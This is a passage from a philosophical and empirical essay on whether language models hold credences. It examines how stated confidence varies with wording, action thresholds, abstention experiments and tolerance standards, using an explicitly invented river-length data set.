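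where *a* and *b* depend on the wording, and the errors for different wordings are unrelated. This can be tested. Across many propositions, the reports under two wordings should correlate, but among propositions with the same signal the correlation should disappear. If it doesn't, the reports have some other source in common. Changing the signal directly should also move the reports under every wording, including wordings that played no part in finding it.

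Passing these tests would be evidence that the model has a settled attitude that is being measured poorly, rather than no settled attitude. The model would still compute the signal afresh from its weights each time it processed a question. But if it always arrived at the same degree for a given question, the signal would be steadier than Norby's proto-credences, which have no fixed degree to return to.

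Even so, an internal state that is the common cause of a model's reports may have no other role. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe of a model's internal states recovered the right answer to 80 questions about cause and effect with 97% accuracy, but the model itself was right less than 40% of the time in each of four answer formats. The right option always came first, so a general reluctance to choose "yes" or "true" could explain the errors. Whatever the cause, the information the probe found didn't determine the model's answers.

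Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use concerns whether an internal state affects what a model does. In one example, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher alters the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it represents the claim as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state was functioning partly as a belief. Zhao and colleagues changed their models' stated confidence but didn't test whether the models' decisions changed too. A researcher could test this for the Danube by strengthening the signal and asking the model to plan the longest possible river cruise. If the model chooses the Danube over the Dnieper more often, the signal is a candidate for a credence. If only the stated percentage goes up, the signal is part of how the model expresses confidence.

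## How much spread a credence can have and still explain choices

A credence should help predict what an agent does, but many choices can be predicted without a precise one. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever she thinks rain is more than 30% likely will take it whether her confidence is 70% or 85%. The same 15-point difference would matter between 25% and 40%. A credence can therefore have more spread and still explain a choice when its average is further from the action threshold, the level of confidence at which the better choice changes.

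### The distance to the action threshold

In Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass task, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns nothing, the threshold is two-thirds. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, extend the rule to a loss of λ points. The expected score from answering is then *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is positive when

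*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer lost 100 points, the threshold would be 99%.

Suppose an agent's confidence varies normally around an average *m* with standard deviation *s*, and the agent compares it with the threshold *t* each time. The agent will then sometimes make the opposite choice to the one its average confidence recommends:

share of choices reversed = Φ(−|*m* − *t*| / *s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Judged by the average confidence, each reversal loses (1 + λ) × |*m* − *t*| points. In the answer-or-pass task, this gives:

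| Average confidence | SD | Choices reversed | Points lost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 19% | 7.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 25% | 2.5 |

The agent in the last row reverses its choice most often but loses only a third as many points as the agent in the row above, because answering and passing are worth nearly the same when confidence is close to the threshold.

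To keep reversals below 5%, the standard deviation can be at most the distance from average confidence to the threshold, divided by 1.645. That limit is about 0.14 when confidence averages 0.90, 0.08 at 0.80, and 0.02 at 0.70.

### Models that state 90% and still pass

Noise around a settled high confidence is unlikely to explain why Ghosh and colleagues' small Qwen2.5 models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. With normal noise, a confidence averaging 0.90 would need a standard deviation of about 0.38 to fall below two-thirds that often, but the maximum for a number between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.30. Noise with a different distribution could barely produce that rate at an average of 0.90. No noise could produce it at an average of 0.95, because at most 15% of the readings could be two-thirds or lower.

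The models may have produced the percentage and the choice in different ways, with no common credence behind them. The correlation between the two was slightly negative, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to −0.03, so the percentages were not a useful guide to when a model would answer.

Alternatively, the models may have had credences but reported them misleadingly. On the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all three confidence signals, the models were right only about 28% of the time. A model with an accurate sense of its own ability would pass on most such questions, so the passes may reflect its confidence better than its stated percentages do. If so, the passes should fall mainly on questions that the model would get wrong.

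A third possibility is that the models didn't follow the scoring rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides strong evidence that models of this size often don't. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. In the prompt, Moon offered the models 1 point for being right, nothing for being wrong and *t* points for abstaining. The threshold is therefore *t*, because abstaining pays better whenever confidence is below it.

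Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. The rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 points without the added line and by 0.8 points with it. Moon's wider set of models included Qwen2.5-7B, the largest size that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Its abstention rate rose only from 53% to 59% as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9, but adding the line raised it to about 90%.

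Moon also looked for choices that no fixed belief could produce. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.5 or less, so it should not answer the same question at 0.9. One version broke this pattern on 40% of questions, though the average was 13.5%. Moon's design can't rule out that stating a threshold changed what the model believed.

In a further test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Some of them gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the probability they were told, so the test doesn't fully isolate the comparison. But a model that can't use a probability it is given will probably also fail to use its own. Failure to follow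 the rule is therefore the best-supported explanation of the 26.8%, and that explanation leaves open whether the Qwen models had credences.

### Whether confidence predicts what models do

More capable models have also failed to adjust their choices to the stakes. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, but they also kept answering about as often. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the models made the best choice given their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

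Wang and colleagues then applied the rule for the models, passing whenever a model's stated confidence was below the threshold. This raised every model's score on the hard questions, but all the scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by passing every time. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how good the confidence reports were.

A model's confidence predicts which questions it will decline better than the stakes predict how many it will decline. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions before giving them the option to abstain. Token-based and stated confidence each predicted abstention, even after the researchers controlled for the other. GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain when its token-based confidence was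 10 points higher. The researchers also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated high from low confidence. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7% at the high-confidence extreme, which is good evidence that the confidence signal helps cause the choice.

However, confidence was only loosely linked to the choice to abstain. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, and the fitted curve implies that it would still abstain on about a third of questions at 90%. A model can therefore abstain when its confidence is high and hasn't dropped, because something else about the question also affects the choice. If so, an observer who treated every unexpected abstention as noise in the credence would overestimate the credence's spread.

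Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to ask a better-informed model for help whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o asked more often as the threshold rose, but it was very cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it asked for help half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

Gemma seldom asked for help when given the original wording, even at high thresholds. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them led Gemma to ask for help on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate. With that paraphrase, Gemma's confidence predicted its requests for help. So wording can determine whether a model uses its confidence at all, and this result doesn't show how well confidence would predict requests under the other 19 paraphrases.

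Kumaran tested eight models in a separate paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The gap persisted when the prompt for this decision was more neutral, and whether the models stated their confidence in numbers or in words.

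In the models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness no better than chance. This suggests that stated confidence partly measures readiness to commit to an answer. That counts somewhat against treating it as a credence, because a credence should affect a choice through how likely the claim seems to be true.

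*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) distinguishes acting on a stated confidence from being right to have it. A model can bet exactly in line with its stated confidence and still be badly calibrated. The paper also cites work in which models' bets, use of tools and responses to challenges from users were often inconsistent with the confidence they had stated separately.

In the medical tasks of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, models estimated the probability of a condition and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, then knowing the choice as well should not help predict whether the patient has the condition. Every model failed this test, but often by a small amount. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. When the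 prompt stated a scoring rule for the probability, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the standard prompt was repeated, while Llama's changed much more. The paper describes passing its tests as closer to "failing to falsify" a reported belief than to proving it.

Smolin and Wilder described the same choice to models in three ways. They told models to act if an event was more than one-third likely, or that missing it would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet at 2 to 1. All three versions set the threshold at one-third. Weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the choice was a bet, but the strongest models largely treated the versions alike. A model that says 60% and refuses a 2-to-1 bet may therefore have a steady credence and a higher threshold for bets. A researcher can check this by testing whether a single shift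 in the threshold explains the model's bets on many propositions.

None of these experiments tested whether a rewording that lowers a model's stated confidence in a claim also makes the model less willing to act on it. If it does, the rewording has changed something that guides the model's choices; otherwise, it has changed only the percentage the model reports.

### Four tolerances and one data set

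In this invented data set, a model gives its confidence in four claims about rivers. The first row repeats the four answers from the original river example, and the other three rows use the same four wordings.

| Claim | Confidence in each wording (%) | Average | SD | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube longer than Dnieper | 87, 71, 80, 62 | 75 | 11 | 25 |
| Danube longer than Rhine | 100, 81, 99, 80 | 90 | 11 | 20 |
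| Dnieper longer than Don | 70, 68, 69, 65 | 68 | 2 | 5 |
| Danube longer than Nile | 21, 18, 22, 19 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

The model can affirm each claim, for 1 point if it is true and a loss of 2 if it is false, or pass. Assume that it acts on the confidence it reports. Four possible tolerances are:

- **Parity with people:** the standard deviation is no larger than the fitted figures for students' repeated answers, which were 7 to 9 points at an average of 90% and at least 13 points for the other averages here.
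- **Reliability:** the whole set has a reliability of at least 0.90.
- **Fixed maximum difference:** no two answers about a claim differ by more than 10 points.
- **Preserved choice:** under normal noise, the model would reverse its choice no more than 5% of the time.

| Claim | Parity | Reliability | Maximum difference | Preserved choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube and Dnieper | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail (22%) |
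| Danube and Rhine | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass (2%) |
| Dnieper and Don | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (27%) |
| Danube and Nile | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (under 1%) |

The four tolerances give the same result only for the Nile claim. The Dnieper and Rhine claims have the same standard deviation, but parity and preserved choice give opposite results for each. Parity is stricter about the Rhine claim because people's confidence varies less near the end of the scale, while preserved choice is more lenient about it because it is farther from the threshold.

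The **parity** standard may come from cases in which people have no credence, and the students answered identical questions rather than reworded ones. Parity is still a useful check on double standards. But it isn't a sufficient test, because an agent's confidence can be as steady as a person's and still fail to predict its choices.

Reliability has a more damaging problem, which is that whether a claim passes can depend on which other claims are tested with it. When all variation between wordings counts as error, the four claims together have a reliability of 0.94. Without the claim about the Nile, reliability falls to 0.57, and the other three claims fail although none of their answers has changed. Reliability is still the right measure for comparing confidence across a particular set of propositions, such as every question in a benchmark, because the research question then determines the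 set.

A fixed limit on the gap between a model's highest and lowest answers looks arbitrary, and it gets harder to meet as researchers try more wordings. If the answers contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected gap is about 10 points for four answers and about 19 for 20. Limiting the average gap between pairs of answers instead avoids penalizing a model for being tested on more wordings.

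If the action threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, answers of 62% and 87% lead to different choices at 25% of thresholds. A 10-point limit therefore means that switching between two wordings changes the choice at no more than 10% of thresholds. That is a reasonable standard for someone who doesn't know how other people will use the confidence score, although whether the limit should be 5, 10 or 20 points depends on how much error they can accept.

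**Preserved choice** makes the verdict depend on the stakes. If a false claim lost 4 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 80%. The claim about the Rhine would then fail, because about 18% of choices would be reversed, and the claim about the Don would pass. It seems odd that a model could gain or lose a credence because someone changed a penalty.

The best reply is that the test shows whether a credence is precise enough for a particular choice, not whether it exists. Confidence of 65 to 70% in the claim about the Don is very steady, and it fails the test only because the threshold is in the middle of that range. The reversals also lose only about 1 point per 100 choices, compared with about 5.5 for the claim about the Dnieper, so a researcher could limit the expected loss instead of the number of reversals.

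A model can also preserve its choice out of habit. A model that always chooses to pass never reverses its choice, and Moon's models came close to this when the line was added. The test therefore needs several thresholds, including some that should change the model's choice.

### What to attribute when a test fails

A model that fails one of these tests may still have a vague credence, though not a precise one. Its credence in the claim about the Dnieper, for example, could be "between 60% and 90%".

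As with any vague credence, the researcher has to test the range on new answers. If a fifth wording produced 45%, the attribution of "between 60% and 90%" would fail. She could propose a wider range, but she would need new wordings to test it.

The range also has to predict choices. An agent whose credence lies between 60% and 90% should affirm the claim at any threshold below 60% and pass at any threshold above 90%. If thresholds are evenly spread from 0% to 100%, this range predicts the agent's choice at 70% of them. A range from 20% to 90% predicts it at only 30%, so widening the range makes the attribution measurably less informative. The range should also differ between claims, since otherwise it may reflect only a habit of answering.

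Using coarser degrees of confidence still leaves borderline cases. If "likely" starts at 65%, three of the four answers about the Dnieper count as "likely" and the fourth doesn't. Someone who uses labels should therefore expect answers near a boundary to get different labels, and should treat this as weaker evidence against a credence than a jump from "likely" to "unlikely".

Researchers are justified in attributing a credence relative to a context when they can identify the context before seeing the answer, and when confidence reported in that context predicts choices made there better than confidence reported in other contexts does. For example, Smolin and Wilder had the models Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between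 the pieces of reasoning. The probabilities given after one piece also generally predicted decisions made after the same piece better than decisions made after another.

It makes sense to attribute different credences to a model after different lines of reasoning, since each may give it different grounds. The reports still had some predictive power across lines of reasoning, so part of the attitude seems to belong to the model and not just to the conversation.

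The four river wordings don't justify context-relative credences so easily. Treating each wording as its own context would be open to Norby's objection that anyone can fit several sets of credences to any agent. The researcher would need a general rule, such as "confidence is lower when the question names the shorter river first", and would have to test and confirm it on new rivers. Even then, the rule might describe only how wording affects the confidence the model reports, unless the model's choices changed in the same way.

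A failed test is not enough to show that the model has no credence in the claim. The researcher should first check that the model can follow the scoring rule when someone gives it the probability. She should also try more than one measure of confidence because, as Keeling and Street argue, a model could have credences that current methods fail to track. Suppose the model follows the rule, but no measure taken under one wording predicts its answers or choices under another any better than the general difficulty of the question does. She then has good reason to conclude that it has no credence in that claim. Ghosh and colleagues' results don't meet this standard. They show that the percentages from those small models were not credences that guided the choice to answer or pass, but the models may have had credences that neither the percentages nor the choices revealed.
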